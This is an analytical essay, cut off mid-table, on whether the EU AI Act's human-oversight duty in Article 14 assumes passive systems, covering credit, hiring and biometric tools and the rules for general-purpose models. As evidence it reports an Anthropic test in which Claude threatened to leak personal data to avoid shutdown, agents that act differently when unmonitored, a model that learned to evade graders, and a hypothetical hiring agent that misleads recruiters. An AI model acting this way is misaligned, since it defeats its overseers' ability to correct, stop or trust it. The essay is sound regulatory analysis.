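# Is the EU AI Act right to assume a passive system? Human oversight of credit, hiring and biometric tools

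## The oversight duty, the passive-system assumption and its defence

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires companies that supply certain AI systems, including credit-scoring software, to build them so that people can oversee them in use. Suppose a bank's software gives a loan applicant a low score based on income, debts and payment history. A loan officer reads the applicant's payslips, notices that a gap between two jobs accounts for most of the low score, and grants the loan anyway. The score did not depend on whether she would review it, and the software does nothing to counteract her decision or adjust to it.

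Critics of the Act argue that Article 14 works only where software is passive, and that newer AI is not. One possible reply is that Article 14 is meant for passive software, and that AI able to work around its overseers falls under a different part of the Act. Whether the reply holds depends partly on the law and partly on facts about the systems.

### Two layers of rules

Chapter III of the Act governs high-risk AI systems. Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, describes two ways a system can legally qualify as high-risk. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs a safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, which cover medical devices, lifts and toys, among other things. The second is to serve a use listed in Annex III. That annex has eight domains, including biometrics, employment and access to essential services, and credit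 scoring falls under essential services.

Chapter V governs general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Providers of the most capable models, which are classed as having systemic risk, must assess and reduce large-scale harms. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 followed the pattern of EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys and radio equipment. The rules on general-purpose models came later. Smuha traces them to the Council's position of December 2022, when ChatGPT had just caught the public's attention, and to stricter additions that the European Parliament proposed in June 2023.

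Most duties fall on either the provider or the deployer. A provider develops a system or a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. In the loan case, the software firm is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the loan officer is the overseer, the person to whom the bank assigns human oversight. A bank that builds a score for its own use is both provider and deployer. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider. An employer that uses a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants could therefore become a provider, perhaps without noticing.

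None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) identifies this law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. So until December 2027, only the model layer of the two is in operation, and the loan officer's bank has no duty under the Act to give her the power she used.

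### What the duty asks for, and what critics object to

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand a system, notice when it goes wrong, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it (the full wording is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). Gardhouse and colleagues object that these requirements "(naively)" assume two things about AI agents: that overseers can follow the relevant behaviour in real time, and that halting or reversing it is technically feasible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to the oversight models behind the Act and similar regimes, which engineers developed for systems with identifiable points at which a person can step in. Both criticisms concern what can be called the "passive-system assumption", that a system produces an output and then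 does nothing more while a person decides what to do about it.

The oversight duty requires a person with the power to intervene, and mere presence does not satisfy it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) draws the same point from the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, under which putting a person between the system and the decision does not take the system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot actually overturn the output. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which most naturally reads as a demand for a person somewhere in the decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) instead describes an overseer as a person who can intervene without being a necessary link in every decision. A loan officer who signs every loan but never dares to depart from the score would give the bank a weak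 argument under Article 22 and none under Article 14.

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) makes a criticism separate from the one about passive systems. It argues that Article 14 depends on humans being able to oversee algorithmic decisions effectively, and that studies have found them poor at it. If this is right, the problem affects even the simplest credit score, so arguments about which systems are passive cannot answer it.

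### Four kinds of system

A system is *passive* if its outputs depend on the case it is given and not on whether or how anyone oversees it. The loan officer's credit-scoring tool is passive if it gives the same file the same score whether she checks every score, one in fifty or none.

An *adaptive* system changes after deployment, through retraining or feedback. For example, a vendor might retrain its applicant-ranking tool every quarter on the candidates recruiters chose to invite. When recruiters override the ranking, their decisions become training data, and the next version ranks similar people differently. The tool has no goal and anticipates nothing, but its output for a given applicant now depends partly on how people oversaw it last quarter, so over the longer run it is not strictly passive. The Act allows for such systems by including the words "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment"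 in its definition of an AI system.

An *agent* plans and carries out several steps using outside tools, with little human approval between steps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews through a calendar, drafts rejection emails and holds a first screening chat. Such an agent can get any of these steps wrong even if it takes no account of the recruiter who is supposed to oversee it.

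*Strategic* behaviour means choosing outputs or actions based on how overseers will respond. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a test in which the AI company Anthropic placed its model Claude in a simulated firm, with access to the firm's email and a broad goal. Claude found messages showing that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. The test was artificial, but it shows what separates strategic behaviour from the other three kinds: the model's action made sense only as a move against the people in charge of it.

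These categories overlap. An agent may or may not be strategic, and strategic behaviour does not require tools. A language model that returns only a score could in principle choose that score to influence its reader. Whether any model used in credit or hiring does this has to be tested by experiment.

Much of the criticism of Article 14 concerns agents that are not strategic. Baum and colleagues use the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each reply, she defeats the purpose of having the agent, but if she reviews the pattern once a week, she sees the harm only after it is done. *Article 14 at runtime*, a contribution to the Commission's online forum Futurium, gives a more technical case in which an agent has permission to read, export and delete data. Each call looks harmless on its own, but the sequence amounts to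 theft. Both problems arise from the number of steps and their combined effects, and can occur even if the agent has no awareness of oversight.

The phrase "passive-system assumption" covers two complaints, one about systems that take many actions in sequence and one about systems that respond to being watched. Answering the second complaint does not answer the first.

### The defence

The defence has three premises.

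1. *Scope.* Article 14 governs narrow scoring tools: systems that return a score, rank, label or match for a person, as in credit, hiring and biometrics.
2. *Passivity.* Those tools are passive.
3. *Allocation.* AI capable of strategic behaviour is a matter for the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and those rules deal with it.

It follows that Article 14 is right to assume a passive system, and that critics who worry about strategic AI should direct that worry at Chapter V. The first two premises imply that the assumption is true of the systems it concerns. The third is meant to show that the layers leave nothing dangerous uncovered. Without it, Article 14 would still be right about scoring tools, but the Act as a whole could have a gap.

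No author seems to have put forward this whole argument. It is reconstructed from parts that come largely from people who criticise the Act or want to supplement it. Gardhouse and colleagues concede that the Act's general approach is "arguably appropriate" for traditional AI, and they name credit-scoring models among the systems that suit its accuracy and robustness requirements. This concession covers much of the first two premises, but it concerns the Act's general approach and Article 15, not oversight in particular. They also hold that some risks of agents are best handled at the level of the model, which is part of the third premise. Their examples are models that reproduce sensitive training data or generate prohibited content, not models that evade an overseer.

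The Futurium contributor puts the contrast most bluntly, writing that treating oversight as something settled at deployment, with a validated model, a dashboard and a written playbook, "fits classifiers. It does not fit agents." This overstates how well that approach fits classifiers, because Article 14 concerns oversight while a system is in use. The loan officer overrides a score at her desk, long after the model was validated. But a classifier does produce a single output at a known moment, and the defence can fairly rely on that.

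Nannini and colleagues come closest to dismissing the strategic worry. In a footnote, they assign to "the domain of science fiction" a system that changes its own goals or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. This does not support the passivity premise, because a system can evade oversight in pursuit of a goal that never changes. In the Anthropic test, Claude threatened its managers for the sake of the goal it already had. Nannini and colleagues also treat evasion as a real risk for agents built on language models, because a model that was rewarded in training for getting past human or automated graders may keep doing so after deployment, even when its instructions forbid it.

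#### What would refute each premise

The scope premise has a legal and an empirical reading. On the legal reading, the Act confines Article 14 to scoring tools, and one agent that lawfully counts as high-risk would refute it. The European Commission's preliminary view, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, already suggests that this reading is wrong, because an agent that classifies as a high-risk system falls under Chapter III like any other. Nannini and colleagues place their recruitment agent in Annex III outright, and a finance agent too if it assesses creditworthiness. On the empirical reading, the premise is only that the systems banks, employers and border authorities actually use in these roles are mostly scoring tools, whatever the law permits. Only evidence about deployment could refute that, and it could become false without any change to the Act.

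In November 2025 the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky warned that the Act's definition of an AI system might not capture the autonomous actions of agents, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (2025). If he were right, Article 14 would not cover some agents. That would make the legal reading's scope premise easier to defend, but the people those agents assess would be worse off. The Commission, however, states on its page that the existing definitions are sufficient to cover agents.

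To refute the passivity premise, someone would have to show that a tool covered by Article 14 gives a different output for the same case when the oversight changes. The retrained hiring tool would probably do so if the trial ran for long enough. That would count against the premise as worded, but it would give the critics little support, since recruiters could still read the ranking, overrule it and switch the tool off. It would be far more damaging if a score changed because the system had detected that someone was checking. A bank could then learn little from its checks about how the system behaves the rest of the time.

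The allocation premise could fail in three ways. Strategic behaviour might appear in models too small to be classed as posing systemic risk. It might emerge only once a company has combined a model with particular tools for a particular task, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers cannot fully anticipate the risks at that stage. The duties in Chapter V might also contain little about oversight.

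Chapters III and V both apply to an agent in a high-risk use, although the defence treats them as alternatives, with strategic AI belonging to Chapter V and scoring tools to Chapter III. Nannini and colleagues describe such an agent, when it runs on another company's general-purpose model, as two regulatory objects: a model under Chapter V and a system under Chapter III, often with a different company answerable for each. However well the model's provider has done its part, the hiring agent's provider must still build the agent so that a recruiter can oversee it as Article 14 requires.

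## What the legal text says about the systems to be overseen

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. A hiring agent, for example, must be built so that a recruiter can oversee it. The provider has to achieve this result, and the paragraph contains no exemption for systems that are hard to oversee. Article 14 would still apply to a system that hid its behaviour from its overseers or resisted a shutdown, and the provider would on the face of it be in breach.

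Article 14 applies whether or not a system is passive, so critics use the word a little loosely when they say that it "assumes" a passive system. It would be more precise to say that the article requires a controllable system, but the controls it lists might work only on a passive one.

### The controls in Article 14

Article 14, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, has five paragraphs. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other high-risk requirements. This applies to foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. The paragraph does not distinguish risks by origin, so it would cover both a scoring model trained on bad data and a system that works around its overseer. Under paragraph 3, the provider can build controls into the system, specify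 controls for the deployer to put in place, or both.

Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Some of these abilities depend much more than others on the system being passive. The power to disregard, override or reverse an output depends on it least. The loan officer can reject a score whatever produced it, provided she sees it before the refusal goes out or can undo the refusal afterwards. But she needs a reason to reject it, which has to come from two other abilities on the list, monitoring the system for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" and interpreting its output correctly. Both fail if the system behaves well only while someone is looking, and she would then have little idea when to use her power to override.

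Another item requires that overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output by default. The clause covers this human tendency but not systems that exploit an overseer's trust. It applies "in particular" to systems that give information or recommendations for decisions people will take, which is as close as Article 14 comes to describing a scoring tool. The words "in particular" suggest that some high-risk systems do more than advise, since otherwise there would be no need to single out the ones that advise.

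The last item is a "stop" button, or something similar, that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. This requirement fits credit scoring poorly, because the software reads a file, returns a number and finishes, and the bank can stop it by no longer using it. A safe halt makes more sense for software that keeps running, such as software controlling a water supply, which Annex III also covers. The stop button supports the critics' claim that the Act assumes a passive system, because it works only if the system does nothing to prevent its use. It also weakens the defence's argument about scope, because it suits systems that do more than score.

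Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, for example from camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the numbered explanations that precede the law's articles, gives the reason that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person. Two reviewers are a sensible safeguard against accidental errors, since the two faces stay the same however many people compare them. They would protect much less against a system that chose its matches to get past reviewers.

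Recital 73 also makes the two-person check easier to meet. The person operating the system can be one of the two, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record their verifications automatically. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In those settings, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

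### Autonomy, and constraints the system cannot override

The best evidence against a passive reading begins with Article 14(3), which requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". *Recital 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains autonomy as some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. If Article 14 covered only tools that give a person a number, oversight would have little variation in autonomy to adjust for.

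However, an autonomous system can still be passive. A credit tool that declines applications by itself has more autonomy than one that advises a loan officer, but it is just as passive if it would decline the same people whether or not anyone audited it. Article 14(3) is therefore good evidence that the duty extends beyond advisory tools, but it gives no reason to think its drafters were considering strategic behaviour.

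Critics could cite two other remarks in Recital 12. The first describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. A hiring tool that its vendor retrains each quarter and ships as a new version might not meet that description, because the vendor makes the change, but the Act covers the tool either way. The second is that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. This has an ordinary reading, in which a ranking tool might have the objective of predicting whom recruiters will invite while its purpose is to find good employees, although it sounds like a warning about AI with goals of its own.

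Recital 73 goes further, calling for oversight measures to guarantee, "where appropriate", that the system has built-in operational constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" and that it is responsive to its human operator. This wording would be unnecessary if every system were a credit score, which cannot override anything. It is meant for systems whose own operation might defeat a limit, and it treats responsiveness as something to secure in advance. But it also covers systems without anything like strategy, such as a machine controller that learns to exceed its speed cap without taking any account of the people supervising it.

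In EU law, recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot impose duties of their own. A court deciding what oversight is "commensurate" with a high level of autonomy under Article 14 could look to recital 73. But the article is weaker than the recital on built-in measures. The recital uses the word "guarantee", while Article 14(3)(a) requires such measures only "when technically feasible".

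The phrase "where appropriate" weakens the recital further, because a provider could treat it as permission to decide that no such constraints are needed. The more natural reading is that constraints are appropriate only for systems that can act, since constraining any other system would be pointless. On that reading, they are clearly appropriate for an agent with access to a company's email, but not for the loan officer's score. Recital 73 cannot create a duty to contain strategic AI on its own, but it does make it hard to maintain that the legislators thought only of passive systems.

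### Annex III lists uses

Read as a legal claim, the scope premise holds only if the Act confines Article 14 to scoring tools. Annex III contains no such limit. Besides biometrics, employment and essential services, it covers critical infrastructure, education, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area it lists particular uses, such as evaluating job candidates or establishing a person's credit score. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, likewise describes the high-risk category in terms of "use cases" and gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples.

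The Act sets a minimum level of technical sophistication for AI systems but no maximum. Recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people, so a bank that adds up points from a hand-made table is not using an AI system. A logistic regression and an agent built on the most capable language model available are both high-risk systems if their provider intends them to evaluate creditworthiness.

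The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, gives the most detailed official account of the systems to be overseen. According to the draft, the "only relevant determinant" of whether a system is high-risk under Annex III, before the Article 6(3) exceptions are considered, is whether its intended purpose includes a listed use. The list is exhaustive, and the Commission can change it only through the formal procedure in Article 7.

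The guidelines are still a draft, and the European Commission notes in them that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a post by a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. No adopted version had appeared by early December. The Commission did finish separate guidelines on the Act's transparency duties, which Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) dates to 12 November.

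The draft also covers only classification, and the Commission has left guidance on meeting the high-risk requirements for later. Technical standards are late too. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development. A provider can therefore tell fairly well whether Article 14 will apply to its system, but will find it much harder to tell what it will then have to build.

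### General-purpose assistants and agents

Paragraph 12 of the draft's general principles may count most against the scope premise. It concerns general-purpose AI systems, which are products such as chat assistants rather than the models they run on. If a company markets its assistant as useful for any kind of office work, and its sales materials and terms of service "do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose, especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The assistant itself would then be high-risk, even if nobody had built a hiring tool from it. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not prevent this if the company's own examples showed recruiters using the assistant to rank CVs.

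A provider could contest this, because the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies and treats foreseeable misuse separately. Paragraph 12 comes close to basing intended purpose on silence and foreseeability, and a court might find that it stretches the definition. The scope premise would fail even without paragraph 12, because no inference is needed for an agent that its provider openly sells for recruitment or that an employer builds for itself. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, lists creating an agent to sift CVs or manage performance among the ways an organisation can become a provider.

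The draft also prevents companies from escaping the rules by splitting a system into harmless parts. Where several AI systems together materially influence a decision about someone, the European Commission would classify them as a single system. The same would apply to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions", if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

The recruitment agent that Nannini and colleagues describe illustrates this. According to the draft, a tool that only arranges interviews or only sends personalised acknowledgements of applications is exempt. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk. An agent that ranks candidates, books the interviews and writes to the applicants is one high-risk system, and its calendar and email functions lose the exemption they would have on their own. The duty to make the system overseeable then covers the whole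 sequence of steps.

The drafting is rough here. Paragraph 75 includes the proviso about a high-risk purpose, but paragraph 90, which repeats the rule for exempt components, omits it and refers only to systems that are part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, paragraph 90 would deny the exemption to any component of any agent. It also refers back to paragraph 72, which is about something else. The Commission may well correct these problems in the final version, but nothing in the draft suggests that it wants to leave agents out.

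### What the exceptions remove

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that serve a listed use but do not materially influence decisions. A system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in past decisions but does not replace or influence them without proper human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The provider itself decides whether its system qualifies, and must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

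Systems that produce scores or rankings mostly cannot use these exceptions. The Commission would not count assigning a score as a narrow procedural task, or making a specific recommendation on a case as preparatory work. No system qualifies if it profiles people, that is, automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their work performance or economic situation. Consumer credit scoring does this almost by definition. The exceptions therefore cover the mildest tools, such as duplicate detectors and file converters, but not those with real influence over people, however sophisticated they are.

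Having a person in the loop does not by itself exempt a system from being high-risk either, and the draft is stricter on this point than *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* suggested. Human involvement has no effect on whether a use falls under Annex III, and it matters for the exceptions only as evidence that the system's task is minor. In one of the Commission's hiring examples, the system is high-risk even though recruiters are free to review and override the candidate ranking.

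Two of the Commission's examples of exempt tools, both from public benefits, should worry people on both sides of the argument. The Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler, because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It would also exempt a tool that transcribes and summarises a conversation with an applicant, if the handler was present and can check the summary. Both are natural tasks for a language model, and a summary can influence a decision by what it leaves out. The exemption depends on the handler reading carefully, but it removes the tool from Article 14, which exists to support such readers.

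### Examples from credit, hiring and biometrics

The draft's examples give a fair idea of the systems officials have in mind. The European Commission also lists some of these examples on its AI Act service desk. The right-hand column combines systems outside the listed uses with systems that qualify for an exception.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | A score based on payment behaviour and income, for consumer loans or mortgages; a credit agency's score passed to a lender | Fraud detection; valuing collateral; monitoring loans already granted; scoring companies |
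| Hiring | Ranking candidates; searching job boards and social media for a shortlist; scoring answers in an online assessment to decide who is interviewed; background checks | Confirming a professional accreditation; scheduling interviews; acknowledging applications |
| Managing workers | Assigning shifts by past performance; setting drivers' pay; suspending tutors' accounts | Allocating desks; planning business travel |
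| Biometrics | Searching camera footage for a fugitive by gait; matching a voice against a database of known speakers | Unlocking a phone; comparing a traveller's face with the photo in their passport |

Credit fits the defence well, because the Commission describes the output of a credit-scoring system as a number, a ranking or a label, which matches the scope premise almost exactly. The credit-agency example is awkward for oversight, however. If the agency is the deployer and a bank only receives the score, the person assigned to oversee the system would seem to work at the agency, while the loan officer who can see the applicant's payslips works at the bank.

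The biometric examples are also matching tools, although some run continuously, following a person from camera to camera. The remote-identification category excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity. An automated border gate that compares a traveller with their passport chip therefore falls outside the category, unless it also searches a criminal database. A police search of a custody photograph against a database falls outside it too, because the suspect takes an active part in having the photograph taken.

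The scope premise breaks down in employment, where some systems, even ones that are not agents, act on a score instead of just returning it for a person to consider. In one example, a tutoring platform computes a performance score from student ratings, completed lessons and punctuality. If the score stays below four out of five for three consecutive weeks, the system suspends the tutor's account for a month, and if low ratings persist, it deactivates the account permanently. In another, a ride-hailing platform adjusts each driver's pay in real time. Oversight exists formally, but in practice the algorithm alone sets pay, and appeals rarely change anything.

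These systems may still be passive. The tutoring system would suspend the same tutors whether or not a manager was reviewing suspensions that week. A third example, a shift scheduler, lowers the priority of workers who decline certain shifts, so it responds to the people it assesses but not to those who oversee it. The passivity premise could therefore hold across much of Annex III even though the scope premise is false as a statement of law.

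Of the hiring examples, one in a footnote comes closest to being hard to classify. The Commission suggests that a system scoring applicants' spoken answers might process video and audio and interact with the applicant "through an avatar". Such a system chooses what to ask next, so the recruiter sees a score from a conversation that the system helped to shape.

### What the drafting history can show

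The order in which the two layers arrived partly supports the defence. The 2021 proposal, which in the European Parliament's account sorted AI into unacceptable, high and limited risk, came before both ChatGPT and the chapter on general-purpose models. Many of the people who designed the high-risk layer probably pictured classifiers. Critics say this too, so both sides can agree on what the drafters had in mind and still disagree about whether it was enough.

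The later addition of Chapter V does not show that it removed strategic or general-purpose AI from the scope of the earlier chapter on high-risk systems. The Council and Parliament adopted both chapters as a single law and connected them through Article 25, which makes a company a provider when it repurposes a system for a high-risk use. Article 25 expressly covers general-purpose AI systems, and legislators would have had no reason to include them there if they had wanted Chapter V alone to govern them. EU courts interpret a law mainly through its wording, context and purpose, and what someone in 2021 imagined a high-risk system would look like is a poor guide to any of these. Under Recital 12, the definition of an AI system should have "the flexibility to accommodate the rapid technological developments in this field".

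The legislators amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, after an MEP had publicly asked whether the Act covered agents. They postponed the high-risk rules, but the European Commission's consolidated text marks no change to Article 14. They may have thought the article would work for agents unchanged. It is at least as likely that they never considered the question, since the European Parliament explains the amendments by practical problems such as missing standards and the work of setting up national authorities.

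## What the rules for general-purpose models cover

Under the allocation premise, strategic AI is a matter for Chapter V. The defence succeeds only if that chapter covers the models that might behave strategically and requires their providers to take effective measures against such behaviour. The chapter covers these models fairly well, but its obligations are weaker than the defence needs, and they address harm on a far larger scale than a single loan or job application.

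### How a model comes to count as posing systemic risk

Chapter V gives every provider of a general-purpose model some duties, but those relevant to strategic behaviour apply only to models with systemic risk. *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the legal definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products other companies build on a model. The European Commission summarises this as "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact.

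A model can enter the class in two ways. One is to have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word fragment it learns from). A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵, so the Act presumes it has high-impact capabilities.

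Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will (Hannes Snellman, *Art. 52 AI Act*). A provider can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

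The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII sets the criteria, which according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to. The European Commission's page about agents says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

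This helps the defence, because the Commission could apply the stricter rules to a fairly small model because of what agents built on it can do. But autonomy and tool use are imperfect signs of strategic behaviour. A model that only returned scores, and chose them to influence its reader, would have little autonomy and no tools. The Commission could still count the ability to evade oversight as a capability, but none of the recital's examples suggests this.

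### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models whether or not they pose systemic risk. Providers must document technical information about the model, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) sets out. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information for a "good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations.

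Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and other cyberattacks. Neither article requires a human overseer for any particular use of the model or includes a power like Article 14's to disregard an output or stop the system.

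Adversarial testing is the duty most likely to uncover strategic behaviour, but a model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use could pass by behaving differently during the test. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research in which AI agents appeared to follow instructions when they expected monitoring and behaved differently otherwise. Good testers try to disguise their tests, so the duty still has value, but a clean result is weaker evidence about a strategic model than about a passive one.

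### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how a provider can meet these duties. Its signatories accept in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) that the safety chapter is relevant to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". A company that only sells a hiring agent therefore has no commitments under that chapter. A model provider that does not sign the Code must comply with Article 55 in another way. When Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 providers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Meta had refused.

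CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each, the provider estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. If the risk remains unacceptable, the provider must restrict or withhold the model.

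Loss of control covers cases in which a model's behaviour escapes effective human oversight. The Code's list of risk sources that providers must consider includes a model's ability to evade oversight, a lack of oversight in use, and collusion with other AI systems. Providers must also test models together with tools and the software that turns a model into an agent. Unlike Article 14, Chapter V and its Code explicitly address evasion, so the defence is right on this point.

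The Code is much less clear about what a provider should do after finding such a capability. Gardhouse and colleagues find "little concrete guidance" on mitigation in it, and no discussion of model-level emergency stops or oversight protocols. The Code refers briefly to making a model's reasoning easier for people to inspect, and mentions techniques to keep a model from bypassing safeguards, but it leaves the choice of measures to the provider. In their view, the measures it lists are better suited to a single harmful request than to an agent that drifts into a bad strategy over a long task.

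Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, call the obligations on these providers "vague" and ask the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, to explain what would count as compliant mitigation of loss of control for agents. The Code's looseness can fairly be defended, since nobody has a proven method for keeping a strategic model under control, and a detailed list from 2025 might have committed providers to techniques that soon proved useless. But this defence does not support the allocation premise, which requires Chapter V to deal with strategic AI, because so far the chapter mainly requires providers to look for it.

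### The Commission's answer on agents

The European Commission says on its page about agents that the rules for both general-purpose models and AI systems apply to them, because an agent typically contains at least one such model and usually has an interface, which makes it an AI system as well. For models, the Commission cites the Code's passages on autonomous capabilities and agentic use. For systems, it cites the high-risk requirements and the Act's ban on harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, which may require safeguards in an agent's design.

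The Commission also says the AI Office has sought bids for technical help with evaluating the safety and security of agents, so the Office is still acquiring some of what it needs to check compliance with the existing requirements of Article 55.

Staes-Polet, of the think tank The Future Society, described the same overlap in a 2025 talk, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*. He argued that model providers bear a particular responsibility because they have the most money and expertise, but he also assigned tasks to system providers and deployers. In risk identification, for example, the model provider maps broad pathways to harm and the system provider works out specific scenarios. The allocation premise is easiest to defend as a division of labour of this kind, but that division gives no reason for Article 14 to leave out strategic systems.

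### When the harm is too small to be systemic

Suppose a hiring agent plays down a strong candidate's experience because it has learned that recruiters question its rankings less often when its summaries support those rankings. The summary misleads a recruiter, who rejects the candidate. This is strategic behaviour by the definition used here, but one rejected application falls far short of a significant impact on the EU market.

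Defenders of the Act can reply that the legal definition concerns risks, and a single case may be evidence of a large risk. If thousands of employers used agents built on the same model, the same tendency could mislead recruiters across Europe, and fundamental rights are among the interests the definition protects. This seems right, but the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and Gardhouse and colleagues show how that condition can exclude ordinary discrimination. Studies have found gender and racial bias in CV screening by language models much less advanced than the leading ones. If the AI Office attributed such bias to the way companies use models, the bias might fall outside the systemic-risk duties. Deception that only very capable models could carry out would meet the condition more easily.

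A better reply is that the high-risk rules cover the individual case. Under the amended text of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a "serious incident" includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, with no minimum number of victims. Unlawful discrimination against one applicant could qualify, and the provider of a high-risk system would then have to report it. A misleading summary that broke no such law might not qualify, but Article 14 would still require that the recruiter be able to oversee the system effectively. The defence can use this reply only if it accepts that Chapter III, which contains the high-risk rules, has to deal with the strategic agent.

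### Models below the threshold

A software firm can run an 8-billion-parameter model on its own servers at little cost and use it to sort CVs. The model's provider has no duty under Article 55 unless the Commission designates the model or finds high-impact capabilities in it by other means. Technology's Legal Edge reports that a smaller variant of a general-purpose model also counts as a general-purpose model, which brings it under Article 53 but not automatically under Article 55.

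The Commission can designate individual models or change the threshold as training methods improve. Both depend on its noticing the problem, and a model that a few hiring vendors use quietly is an unlikely candidate, particularly since the number of users is one of the criteria for designation. The high-risk rules have no computing threshold, so an agent that ranks candidates falls under Article 14 however small its model. If strategic behaviour requires very large models, the gap would matter little for the allocation premise. The threshold is not evidence that it does, because it measures computation and was not designed to mark the point at which models start to take account of their overseers.

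### A CV-screening agent in practice

Suppose a software firm with six employees pays for access to another company's model, which has systemic risk. The firm adds instructions, a calendar and an email account, and sells the result under its own name as a recruitment agent. The agent ranks applicants, holds a first chat with them and books interviews. A private logistics company uses it to hire warehouse staff. Such an agent is high-risk, so the three companies would have the following duties.

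| Company | Role | Main duties | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Inform downstream firms; test the model; mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | AI Office |
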